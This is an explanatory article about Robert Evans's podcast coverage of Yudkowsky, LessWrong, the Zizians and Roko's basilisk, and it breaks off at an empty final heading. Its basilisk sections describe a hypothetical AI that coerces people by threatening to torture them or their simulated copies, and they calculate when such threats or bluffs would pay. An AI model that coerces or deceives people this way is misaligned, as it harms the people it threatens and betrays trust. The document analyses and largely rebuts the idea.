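# Robert Evans on Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong and Roko's basilisk

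## What has Robert Evans said about Yudkowsky and the rationalists?

Robert Evans is an American journalist who hosts *Behind the Bastards*, a podcast about what its publisher calls "the worst humans in history". He usually reads a long script to a guest, often a comedian. He also contributes to *It Could Happen Here*, a current-affairs show in the same feed. In 2024 he made two episodes about the cult-like side of AI enthusiasm. In 2025 he made four about a violent group that had broken away from the rationalists, the community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He said the community was fertile ground for cults, and his evidence included Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help create it.

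### Who the rationalists are

Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, began publishing essays on clear thinking in 2006, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog where readers could post their own essays. His early essays, the Sequences, drew the rationalists together, according to Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making smarter-than-human AI safe. In *The Zizians and the rationalist death*, the journalist Max Read writes that this long campaign has made Yudkowsky's worries and style of thinking prominent in the AI industry.

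Evans also often mentions the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and effective altruism. CFAR runs workshops that teach reasoning techniques. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It is separate from the rationalist movement, though the two share many members and ideas.

The Zizians are named after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who was once part of the rationalist community and attended one of its workshops. LaSota later turned on the community's institutions, and in November 2019 she and several others, wearing robes and Guy Fawkes masks, blocked the entrances to a CFAR reunion. Asterisk describes the Zizians as a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists and links them to six violent deaths. The reporter who writes the newsletter iosphere calls them "disunited" and notes that they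 face charges ranging from trespassing to homicide. One of the dead was a Border Patrol agent who was shot in Vermont in January 2025, two months before Evans's series came out.

| Date | Episodes of *Behind the Bastards* |
|---|---|
| 30 January 2024 | "Tech Bros Have Built A Cult Around AI", part one |
| 1 February 2024 | The same, part two |
| 12–21 March 2025 | "How Harry Potter Fanfic Inspired a Death Cult"; "Birth of a Cult Leader"; "How The Zizians Went Full On Death Cult"; "The Zizian Murder Spree" |
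| 30 December 2025 | Rerun of the first two Zizians episodes |
| 1 January 2026 | Rerun of the last two |
| 15 January 2026 | Listeners' questions, with a remark on the Zizians series |

### The cult of AI, 2024

The two episodes from early 2024 adapt an article Evans wrote for *Rolling Stone*. He had just returned from the Consumer Electronics Show, the technology industry's yearly fair in Las Vegas, and he opened Behind the Bastards' *Part One* (2024) with the Rabbit R1, a small device he had seen launched there that carries out spoken orders through the user's apps. In the launch video, its chief executive asked it for a pizza and said the most ordered option would be fine.

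Evans thought this showed a wish to hand over the power to choose, which reminded him of cults. He described the Finders, a group whose leader told followers to take a job in some city, or to follow a stranger for a year and take notes. He used a phrase from Robert Lifton's studies of cults, "voluntary self-surrender," to describe how such people gain a purpose and give up the burden of choosing a life. Evans took the idea from a 2021 *New Yorker* article by Zoë Heller, along with Lifton's suggestion that an early sense of confusion or dislocation makes people long for such surrender. Evans argued that the younger AI enthusiasts had experienced enough dislocation to feel that longing. They grew up with the attacks of September 2001 and the crash of 2008, went into technology because everyone called it safe, and then watched the layoffs begin.

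This argument is loose, and Evans half admitted it, telling his guest, the comedian Ify Nwadiwe, that the gadget was not the most direct parallel he would offer. A person who lets a machine pick the pizza gives up very little. The dislocation story fits nearly everyone of a certain age, as Evans noticed himself ("like all of ours"), so it can't explain why some of them became devotees of AI and most did not. His argument about recruitment is stronger. At panel after panel he heard executives, including a Google vice-president, warn that anyone who did not adopt AI would fall behind, and he compared this to the way cults stir up a fear and then sell the cure for it.

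Evans's main target was Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that letting people die by blocking an AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". Evans compared this to the Church of Scientology. Scientologists call their practices "tech" and promise that it will rid the planet of insanity, war and crime. Anyone who stood in its way could be declared "fair game", which meant that Scientologists were allowed to injure them or take their property. If delay is murder, Evans reasoned, then people who cause delay are murderers, and everybody agrees that murderers deserve punishment.

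Evans granted that Andreessen has said nothing of the kind, and that the manifesto even says people are not its enemies. He was therefore comparing a policy that a church wrote down with one he could imagine somebody eventually adopting. His worry about the rhetoric is fair, but it is not evidence that anyone has acted on it. He was similarly careful when he compared technology executives to Keith Raniere, the leader of the NXIVM cult. He said that they are not Raniere, but that they see money in copying Raniere's promise that great benefits will follow if you accept some pain first.

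The last part of the episode dealt with effective accelerationism, the movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and without restriction. Evans read from one of its early documents, which describes an unstoppable force and promises immense power over "the future of consciousness" to those who control it first. He called this belief in "a god built by atheists who like money a lot". He then discussed Nick Land, the philosopher whose idea of "techno-capital" the movement borrows, and an essay of Land's titled "Hyper-racism". Andreessen's manifesto lists Land among the people worth reading, but the connection is thin because the list doesn't show which of Land's views Andreessen shares.

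In all of this Evans never named Yudkowsky, LessWrong or the basilisk. It would have been odd for him to make them the villains, because Yudkowsky and Andreessen are at opposite extremes of the argument over AI. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems, which would be mass murder by the reasoning of Andreessen's manifesto. Evans came closest to Yudkowsky's subject when he praised Nikki Pope, a lawyer at the chip company Nvidia. Pope had said at the fair that biased algorithms are an existential threat to the groups they disadvantage, and Evans took her to mean that this harm is more realistic than an AI that goes crazy and kills everyone.

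He had read about the rationalists, though. The source list on the episode's official page, Behind the Bastards' *Part One*, includes an article about "TESCREAL", an acronym that critics of Silicon Valley coined for a group of futurist movements. The R stands for rationalism and the EA for effective altruism. People who use the term tend to treat those who fear AI and those who worship it as closely related, and anyone who learned about the rationalists this way would be primed to see them as a religion.

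According to its official description, the second episode, Behind the Bastards' *Part Two*, is about how tech people "recreated Hell using AI". The phrase may refer to the basilisk, whose victims suffer at the hands of a future machine, which is a reason to suspect that Evans had reached the subject by February 2024. The description doesn't name the basilisk or Yudkowsky, or indicate what Evans thought of either.

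### The portrait of Yudkowsky, 2025

The rationalists became a central subject in Evans's series on the Zizians. Behind the Bastards' *CZM Rewind* (2025) summarises the first two parts, and Behind the Bastards' *CZM Rewind* (2026) summarises the last two. Both are machine-written summaries of the reruns, reliable enough for the general argument but not for Evans's wording or for details. One turns CFAR into "CIFAR", and the other describes the Zizians' landlord as killed in a stabbing and also as alive afterwards.

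According to the first summary, Evans presented Yudkowsky as the founder of a movement that teaches people to win by optimising themselves, so that they can save the world from a godlike AI. He compared it to Dianetics, the self-help therapy that L. Ron Hubbard launched in 1950 and later built into Scientology. He saw the likeness in the private vocabulary, the treatment of thinking as a technology and the messianic goal. A year earlier, Evans had also compared Andreessen to Scientology, though Andreessen wants the opposite of what Yudkowsky wants.

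Some of this is accurate. Yudkowsky set out to improve how people think, coined a lot of jargon, and began teaching rationality partly because he could not get his warnings about AI across to people who reasoned badly. The summary also ties the AI threat to his phrase about raising the "sanity waterline", which comes from a 2009 LessWrong essay about religion. In it, Yudkowsky asked what general thinking skills would leave religious belief without support. Evans or the software may have conflated the two subjects.

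The comparison fails on the features that turned Dianetics into Scientology. Hubbard's church sells its training by the course and keeps its higher teachings from beginners. The Sequences have been free to read since Yudkowsky wrote them, and readers tell him he is wrong in the comments. A similarity in vocabulary and ambition would also cover many political movements and most schools of psychotherapy, so Evans's case has to rest on other evidence, mainly what he says happened among Yudkowsky's followers.

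### The fan fiction

Evans gave even more weight to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a 122-chapter fan fiction novel that Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015. In it, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at Hogwarts with a scientific education and starts running experiments on magic. Evans put the book in the title of his first episode and in the subtitle of the last, "Exactly How Harry Potter Fanfic Killed A Border Patrol Agent". According to the summaries, he treated it as a foundational text, close to scripture, that carried Yudkowsky's theories to a wide online, nerdy audience. He counted among its disciples Caroline Ellison, who ran cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm and later testified against him.

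The Sequences were largely complete and LessWrong was a year old before the novel's first chapter appeared, so the novel was recruiting to an existing community and "foundational" is the wrong word. Read's description of it as many rationalists' "gateway" is more accurate. Evans is still right about the novel's influence, and he is not alone in pointing it out. A podcast devoted to the novel bills it as the fan fiction "that created the modern world", and its host, Anthea, lists the Zizians series as further reading in *Ep. 1*.

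According to the summary, Evans also describes the novel's Harry as a genius and a sociopath who uses rationality to dominate other people. This description has some basis in the novel, where Harry is arrogant, manipulates classmates and teachers, and has a cold "dark side" that he calls on under pressure. When he is asked in his first Defence lesson for unusual ways to use ordinary objects in combat, he comes up with one way to kill after another.

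But Harry cares about others to the point of distress, which a sociopath would not. The suffering of the prisoners in Azkaban, the wizards' jail, torments him. He drives off Dementors, the creatures that guard it, by thinking that humanity will one day end death. When he learns that snakes can talk, he pauses over lunch to wonder whether he has been eating creatures that think. Most of the coldness in the book comes from Professor Quirrell, the brilliant teacher who turns out to be the villain Voldemort, and Harry's worst mistake is to trust him.

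According to the second summary, LaSota justified deadly force with "Quirrell's algorithm", the lesson that one should strike with full intent to kill and not flinch. A reader who follows that lesson is taking advice from the novel's villain, a murderer. Yudkowsky bears some responsibility, because he gave Quirrell many of the novel's most quotable lessons and let Harry admire them for most of its length. Still, writing a persuasive villain is very different from founding a death cult, and the charge in Evans's subtitle does not reflect that difference.

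### What the Zizians took from him

Evans also linked Yudkowsky to LaSota through decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In its best-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem, a being that predicts choices very well has already put a large sum in one box, but only if it foresaw that you would take that box and leave a second, smaller prize behind. Yudkowsky's answer, which he called timeless decision theory, is roughly that you should choose as though your choice determined what kind of reasoner the predictor saw. You would therefore leave the smaller prize and receive the large sum.

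Evans used *The Zizians*, an archived website about the group, as a source. It describes how LaSota's circle applied a later version of this theory. They reasoned that giving in to a threat is also a choice of strategy, and one that makes you the sort of person threats work on, so it is never valid to surrender. According to the summary, Evans told his listeners that some people who followed this logic thought they must use maximum force immediately in any confrontation, and he placed that conclusion on the fringe of the movement. That is fair, because nothing in Newcomb's problem requires anyone to fight to the death over unpaid rent, and a policy of always escalating does badly against opponents who escalate too.

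Evans also portrays Yudkowsky as less sinister than the episode titles suggest. In the second part, again at second hand, Evans said that Yudkowsky dismissed the basilisk as nonsense while LaSota went on fearing it. He also said that LaSota got into trouble by following too strictly Yudkowsky's advice to act from good character rather than calculate consequences. She refused to work unpaid overtime at her first technology job, which lasted one day, and turned down $7,000 because collecting it meant falsifying some paperwork. She decided that virtue did not work, grew angry with Yudkowsky and began to write about remaking herself as a psychopath, modelled on the Sith of *Star Wars*. In this account, LaSota's worst ideas came after she had broken with Yudkowsky, though she still imitated his style on her blog and stretched his notion of a "hero contract" into a claim that the community owed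 her its energy.

*Rationalism and EA on the Behind the Bastards podcast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Evans's series on the Zizians about as fair a treatment as one could hope for from outside. It credits him with having read very large parts of the primary sources and with stressing that rationalism is not itself a cult. According to a machine summary of Behind the Bastards' *Part Two* (2026), Evans said while answering listeners' questions in January 2026 that the Zizians episodes had satisfied him most, because they followed people step by step from basic logic to a murderous view of the world.

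## What was Roko's basilisk, and how did LessWrong react to it?

Roko's basilisk is named after Roko Mijic, a prolific and well-regarded contributor to LessWrong who posted as Roko, and the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. In July 2010, while an intern at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), Mijic wrote a post that combined two of Yudkowsky's ideas, timeless decision theory and a proposal about what an ideal AI should want, and drew a horrible conclusion from them.

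### The decision theory behind it

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem in 1960. In one version, the open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that you would leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise.

There is a good argument for taking both boxes. The predictor has already acted, so whatever the closed box holds, you will be $1,000 richer if you take the other one too. Causal decision theory, the standard academic view, favours taking both because it rates an act by what it causes. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000.

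Yudkowsky would leave the $1,000 because the predictor made its forecast by running or modelling the same reasoning that produces your decision. In his view, you should therefore choose as if you were determining the result of that reasoning in both the forecast and your decision.

He treated the prisoner's dilemma in the same way. Two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, you earn more by defecting. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, your moves will always match, so you are choosing between $10 and $1, and you should cooperate. This holds even if the copies never communicate and live centuries apart. People on LessWrong called bargains of this kind "acausal trade". An acausal threat is one that works in the same way, because its target predicts it.

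The theory was unfinished in 2010. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a sceptics' site long critical of LessWrong, notes that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on the theory left the formal algorithm for later. Nobody could therefore prove how an agent using the theory would respond to a threat.

### Roko's argument

The other ingredient was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's informal goal for an ideal AI. Such an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky has called the idea obsolete as of 2004, the year he published it, but people were still discussing it as a serious plan in 2010.

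On 22 July Roko wrote about the guilt of donors who gave so much to the Singularity Institute that they neglected their families. He followed it the next day with "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which contained the basilisk. Its reasoning, with the steps spelled out, goes like this:

1. An AI that pursued humanity's considered wishes would want to exist as early as possible, because about 150,000 people die every day and it could save many of them.
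2. It would arrive sooner if people who knew about existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity's future, gave more money to reduce them.
3. Some of those people might work out that the AI would punish anyone who knew and gave too little. They would then give more in order to escape.
4. An AI that reasoned in Yudkowsky's way would see that those people had been predicting its policy. It would have a reason to adopt the policy of punishing, even though the donations lay in its past.
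5. The threat could work only on people who had thought of it, so they would be the likeliest targets.

If the guilty were dead by then, the AI could punish simulated copies of them. Having a copy punished in your place was less reassuring on LessWrong than elsewhere, because Yudkowsky held that an accurate enough copy of you is you.

Roko's scenario required donors to give all of their disposable income. He pictured a pleasant future for people who had ignored the problem and "a living hell" for perhaps the least generous half of those who had tried to help. He thought this unjust and offered it as an objection to coherent extrapolated volition, which he wanted designers to replace with a goal that could not lead an AI to threaten its supporters. When another commenter remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates instead of donations, Roko replied, "I am on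 the side of the mob with pitchforks."

Rob Bensinger (2015), a MIRI employee, quoted that exchange in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* to show that later writers had reversed Roko's conclusion. Roko argued that nobody should build this sort of AI because it would torture people, whereas in the popular retelling the threat of torture is a reason for everybody to help build it.

Bensinger is right about Roko's purpose, but the post also contained practical advice that fits the popular version better. Roko suggested that a worried donor buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to give any winnings to AI research. If quantum physics splits the world into many branches, as Yudkowsky believes, the donor wins in one of them and gives the AI the money it demanded. Roko objected to such an AI, but he was also trying to buy it off. When a commenter asked whether he was following his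 own advice, he answered "sure".

### Why the argument fails

Commenters on LessWrong generally rejected the argument, mainly because an AI that already exists cannot change past donations. Torturing someone for giving too little would use up its resources without making it exist any sooner.

That settles the matter for an AI that follows causal decision theory. It does not quite settle it for one that follows Yudkowsky's theory, which was meant for agents who stick to a policy even after the moment when it could have paid off. For that kind of AI one has to ask what the whole policy of threatening is worth. Let *p* be the chance that the target gives in, *b* the AI's gain if they do, and *c* the cost of punishing them if they don't. On average the policy is worth

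*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Suppose *b* is 100 and *c* is 1, in whatever units the AI cares about. If the target has a 50% chance of giving in, the policy is worth 50 − 0.5 = 49.5, so the AI should threaten. If the target will never give in, the policy is worth −1, so the AI should leave them alone.

With these numbers the threat breaks even when *p* is 1/101, just under 1%. An AI facing people it could not tell apart would therefore need only a few of them to give in to make threats worthwhile. But Roko's AI is supposed to be a superb predictor, so it could consider people one at a time, and it would gain nothing by threatening somebody it knew would refuse. Roko's picture of half the donors in hell does not fit such an AI, because every punishment would mean that a threat had failed.

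So the best defence against acausal blackmail is to refuse it predictably. Yudkowsky gave this answer in his first reply to Roko, where he said to accept acausal bargains that benefit both sides and ignore acausal blackmail. He thought this was obvious, though he admitted that nobody had yet proved it within his theory.

The formula also applies only if the target gives in because the AI really will punish. An AI would do better if people believed the threat but it never carried the threat out. In the example above, it would gain 50 by bluffing and 49.5 by following through. Bluffing fails only if the targets can tell the difference, which would require understanding the workings of a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Two programs that could read each other's code might be able to tell, but a human in 2010 could not. Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself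 included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even on purpose.

Roko's argument also has the flaw that defeats Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God to be on the safe side. A different god might punish exactly the people who believed for that reason. Yudkowsky noted in the original discussion that one could just as easily imagine an AI opposed to Roko's, and a donor who appeased one would have no protection from the other. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko made the same objection to his own argument in 2020.

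Yudkowsky also replied that an AI that tortured people over their donations would not be doing what humanity wants. This reply is weaker than the others because Roko worried that a goal that sounds kind might permit terrible things once a powerful machine pursued it. Saying that the goal is supposed to be kind doesn't address that worry.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied that he did not usually talk like this but would make an exception. "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," he wrote, then warned people in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, since only such thoughts could give those superintelligences a motive to carry out the blackmail. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people "horrible nightmares" or giving distant superintelligences that motive. Roko had mentioned that somebody at the institute was already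 having such nightmares.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the comments within four hours. In a notice that RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* preserves, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case".

Roko deleted everything he had written on the site and left. He came back briefly some months later to say he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas", and he put the odds of the harm he feared at about one in 500.

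Moderators removed discussion of the basilisk for about five years. One reader protested with blackmail, threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time LessWrong censored a post, in the hope of provoking a harmful regulation and so making the end of the world very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky followed his own advice and did not give in.

The ban backfired. The deleted discussions were largely rebuttals, so frightened readers could easily learn that LessWrong had banned an idea, but they had trouble finding the reasons to dismiss it. Some of them wrote to RationalWiki for help, and its editors say they created their article because of these emails. The article was the main public account for several years. The emails are good evidence that the idea distressed some people, but the editors don't say how many they received. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist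 Beth Singler also describes "uproar and anxiety" on the forum.

The story became famous in July 2014, when David Auerbach wrote about it in *Slate* under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" by the basilisk. Bensinger objected that Auerbach had glossed over how many of them, if any, believed in it. The complaint is fair, since Auerbach's main charge was that they were credulous.

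Later that year the webcomic *xkcd* made a joke about the basilisk, and LessWrong members discussed it in a thread titled *xkcd on the AI box experiment* (2014). Many of them were exasperated with Yudkowsky. One called his approach "completely wrong headed" and drafted a good-humoured apology for him to use instead. Another proposed that MIRI raise money by selling plush basilisks.

A third complained that several people had lost access to LessWrong's Facebook group without warning after discussing the *Slate* article there. Yudkowsky replied that he had been banning everyone who made stupid comments in the group, and that people mocking the basilisk were a legitimate target. Four years after the deletion, his handling of the subject was still making people curious about it. The ban on discussing the basilisk on LessWrong had ended by October 2015, when the site posted a page explaining Roko's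 argument.

### What Yudkowsky was afraid of

Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He was shocked that Roko, who thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly published it. Yudkowsky said he never believed Roko's version was right, but he feared that some unknown variant might work. Since nobody stood to benefit from reading about any of them, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He treated it as a possible information hazard, meaning true information that does harm when it spreads. He has also called removing the post "a huge mistake".

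Much of this fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010. He was plainly angry in the comment, and he mentioned the nightmares. He wrote about "distant superintelligences" and never said that a benevolent AI would torture anyone. He also doubted that anybody foolish enough to dwell on these superintelligences knew enough to be in danger.

But Yudkowsky sounded more frightened in 2010 than he did afterwards. He wrote that Roko's post "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things" and referred to "a genuinely dangerous thought". If he considered the idea obviously wrong, it is also hard to explain the word "hopefully" in the deletion notice, unless he had the variants in mind.

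A critic in the comments under Bensinger's post quoted several of these lines and rejected the later explanation. The critic thought Yudkowsky had found the argument plausible enough that somebody might repair it, and was "genuinely scared by it". Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had admitted as much, and that fear that a variant might work was one of Yudkowsky's three motives, along with the nightmares and his outrage at Roko. Both accepted that Yudkowsky did not believe Roko's argument as it stood but took the general type of threat seriously, and the 2010 comment supports both points.

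They disagreed more sharply about whether he should have closed the discussion. LessWrong was then the main place where people talked about how an AI design might go wrong, and Roko thought he had found a design that would go horribly wrong. The critic argued that if Roko was right, anyone who might build such an AI needed to know. Bensinger thought someone with a risky idea should raise it privately first. The critic answered that there was no private list of everyone who might one day build an AI.

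Bensinger did not defend Yudkowsky's actions. If the idea might be dangerous, denouncing it loudly in a public thread was a mistake, and if it was harmless, the long ban only made people think it was dangerous.

### What LessWrong's readers thought

Outsiders have found it hard to judge how much people at LessWrong feared the basilisk. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) treats it mainly as a joke at LessWrong's expense and is unsure how seriously anyone there took it. The best figures come from a 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong, many of whom had by then moved on to other blogs. Of the roughly 2,080 people who answered a question about whether they knew of the thought experiment, 73% said they did. Among those who said where they had read the argument, 323 named Roko's post and 314 named RationalWiki, which shows that deleting the post did little to stop the argument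 from spreading.

| Question | Yes | Yes, with a reservation | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%): its conclusions don't apply, for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |
| Have you ever felt anxious about the basilisk? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%): only because I worry about everything | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%): only because I worry about everything | 1,522 (94.5%) |

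The 5% who called the argument correct probably include some who were joking or careless. A few per cent of people will agree to almost anything in a survey, and the organisers regretted not checking for this by asking whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus. Eight of the 75 had also said they did not know what the basilisk was. But a real believer might have skipped the questions or lied.

A fifth of those who answered had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, which RationalWiki's editors took as a sign of "non-negligible ongoing concern". "Ongoing" is too strong, because the question covered even a moment's unease at any time in the past. When asked about their longest spell of worry, 93 of 1,518 people reported a day or more, and 13 reported a month or more.

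Respondents who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as the others to have donated to MIRI. Critics have accused MIRI of profiting from the fear, but people who worry about the basilisk probably also worry about AI in general, which is a reason to donate to MIRI anyway.

The respondents volunteered six years after the event, and the people the basilisk had upset most may have left long before. A low average also doesn't rule out the rare reader who, like Ziz LaSota, became preoccupied with the idea.

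## Did Evans describe the basilisk accurately?

Evans got the threat and the alarm it caused roughly right. He was wrong about where the idea came from, and he made Yudkowsky's reaction sound calmer than it was.

The only written version of Evans's account is second-hand, a machine summary of Behind the Bastards. According to its timestamps, he reached the basilisk about 58 minutes into the combined rerun of parts one and two, just after Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory. He spent three minutes on it before turning to the fiction he thought had inspired it, then about two more minutes in part two while describing LaSota's fears.

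| What Evans reportedly said | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A future AI will torture people who knew of it and did not help to create it | Right in outline |
| The idea is a digital Pascal's wager | Fair as shorthand |
| It disturbed some members so badly that LessWrong labelled it an infohazard and banned it | Right about the distress and the ban |
| Knowing about it obliged people to work towards the AI | True of the threat, but not the reason for the ban |
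| It comes mainly from Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Wrong |
| "Infohazard" comes from the SCP Foundation, not directly from Nick Bostrom | Possible for the short word, wrong for the concept |
| Yudkowsky quickly dismissed the idea | Too kind to Yudkowsky |

### The threat and the ban

Roko's AI threatened donors who knew about existential risks but gave too little money. Evans gives the popular version, in which people must help create the AI. The difference is small, because Roko expected the donations to bring the AI about sooner.

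Evans also had good grounds for saying that the idea upset people. Yudkowsky's deletion notice mentioned psychological damage. A MetaFilter post, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), describes LessWrong posters trying to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that a future AI could not reconstruct them and torture the copy. The post gives no numbers, but the effort it describes suggests that these posters took the idea seriously.

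The summary is wrong that LessWrong banned the idea because knowing about it created a duty to build the AI. That supposed duty was how the threat was meant to work on someone who believed it. Yudkowsky gave other reasons for the ban, and he told readers to ignore such threats.

### Pascal's wager

Many writers have compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* calls it a "transhumanist Pascal's Wager", and The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* adds that most religions make basically the same threat, that a benevolent superintelligence will torture you forever if you don't support it. In both the wager and the basilisk, you make a sacrifice now in case an unlikely story about the afterlife turns out to be true.

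But Roko's AI, unlike Pascal's God, decides whether to punish by something like predicting how you in particular will respond to the threat. Being known to be stubborn is therefore the best protection available against Roko's AI, but it doesn't help an unbeliever in Pascal's case. Pascal also relied mainly on the promise of infinite happiness and said little about punishment.

According to the summary, Evans presented timeless decision theory as a way to beat a hostile AI. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which he had just explained to his listeners, isn't hostile, and it rewards people who reason as Yudkowsky recommended.

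### Ellison's machine

Ellison published "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" in 1967. Its villain is AM, a military computer that becomes conscious, kills almost everyone and keeps the last five people alive underground to torture them. When the story opens, it has been torturing them for 109 years. Chrononauts' *Episode 46.5 transcription* (2025), a transcript of a science fiction podcast, begins with AM's most famous speech. AM says, "Let me tell you how much I've come to hate you." It adds that if the word "hate" covered every tiny stretch of its 387.44 million miles of circuits, that would not express a billionth of what it feels.

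Roko imagined an AI arising from "a positive singularity", a future in which superintelligence turns out well, and he suggested that it might punish people "as an incentive to get people to donate more". It doesn't hate anybody, and if everyone gave in, it would have what it wanted and nobody to punish. AM wants its prisoners to suffer, so they have nothing to bargain with.

Another difference is that AM keeps its victims' original bodies alive, while Roko's AI could punish simulated copies of people who had died long before. Liptak's *Trapped in the machine* pairs Ellison's story with "USS Callister", a *Black Mirror* episode about digital copies of real people trapped inside a game. The episode is closer to the basilisk than Ellison's story is, but it came out seven years after Roko's post.

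The basilisk does resemble Ellison's story. A blog post of July 2026, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, finds "definite echoes" of Ellison in it, though the post points to a vengeful God as the older precedent. Many of LessWrong's readers must have known the story, and it may have influenced how they pictured the punishment. But Evans reportedly said that the basilisk was *primarily* based on it. Roko's post doesn't mention Ellison, and his argument doesn't need the story. It depends on two of Yudkowsky's ideas, his decision theory and coherent extrapolated volition, and would have to be rebuilt if either were removed.

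According to the summary, the speakers also call the *Terminator* films the Old Testament of rationalism and trace the community's fear of AI to them and to Ellison. Yudkowsky had been complaining about this comparison for years. In a 2007 essay about the mistake of treating fiction as evidence, he wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people usually asked if he meant something like *The Terminator*. A year later he wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and explained that it could kill you anyway because you are made of atoms it could use for something else. Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, tries to exterminate humanity because it sees people as a threat, and AM torments people out of hatred, but Yudkowsky's AI could kill them without either motive. The worry about runaway machine intelligence didn't start with Ellison, either. In 1965, two years before AM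 appeared, the statistician I. J. Good described machines designing ever better machines.

Evans's claim that rationalists borrow heavily from fiction is better supported. LaSota took the name Ziz from a character in the online novel *Worm*, an angel-like being who manipulates the future towards bad ends. The word "basilisk" also has a literary history, but it traces back to a different author.

### "Basilisk" and "infohazard"

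David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" is about a computer-generated image that kills people who look at it. In 1999 Langford followed it with a piece in *Nature*, written as an internet FAQ, that calls such images basilisks. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* traces the word to this sort of science fiction, where a basilisk is an idea or image that exploits a flaw in the human mind. Roko's argument got the name because just hearing it was supposed to put you in danger. If Evans wanted a short story behind the basilisk, Langford's would have been a much better choice.

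The SCP Foundation is an online fiction project, begun in 2007, in which many authors write the files of a secret organisation that locks away dangerous and impossible objects. Some of the objects are pieces of information that harm whoever takes them in. In 2011, Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published "Information Hazards", a paper on how knowledge can do harm.

Evans could be right that rationalists picked up the shortened term "infohazard" from SCP, but the dates alone don't prove it, because a project can start years before its writers adopt a particular word. The summary is also inconsistent about whether the term originated with SCP or was popularised by the rationalists' contact with SCP. The second, weaker claim is easier to believe.

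Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. His examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and the ending of a film you haven't seen. Information can be hazardous in this sense without having supernatural powers. When rationalists discuss whether to publish research that could help someone make a biological weapon, they are using Bostrom's idea, even if they call it something else.

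The basilisk fits Bostrom's definition badly. The definition covers only true information, so if Roko's argument is false, it doesn't qualify, even if it distresses people. It is more like Langford's images, which cause harm whether or not they convey any information. Yudkowsky avoided this difficulty by treating the post as a *potential* hazard. He did not use the word "infohazard" in his angry 2010 reply, so Evans was applying a later label. This is a small fault, since the label describes Yudkowsky's policy well enough.

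### Did Yudkowsky quickly dismiss it?

In part two, Evans reportedly said that Yudkowsky rejected the basilisk because a perfectly logical AI would not waste resources on such threats. This is a good argument, and LessWrong's wiki entry, *Roko's basilisk*, gives it as the main reason the threat fails. But Yudkowsky did not give Roko that argument in 2010. He warned against thinking about blackmailers in detail, and suggested that a friendly AI should undo whatever people had achieved for a real blackmailer, so that superintelligences would have no motive to try blackmail. He would not have planned for blackmail if he had thought the whole subject was nonsense.

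By June 2014, Yudkowsky believed that the basilisk would not work. But according to *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, he would not explain why, because he thought it unsafe for people to discuss bargains with possible superintelligences in public. Shapira, in *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*, an interview with Roko, writes that the post made Yudkowsky "freak out". Shapira's description is closer to the record than Evans's.

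This is an odd mistake for a hostile critic. Evans's comparison with cults would have been stronger if he had described a leader who shouts at a follower, deletes the follower's post and forbids discussion of it for years, instead of one who calmly explains why there is nothing to fear. Evans may have mistaken Yudkowsky's later explanations for his response in 2010, or the software may have left out a qualification.

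### LaSota's fear

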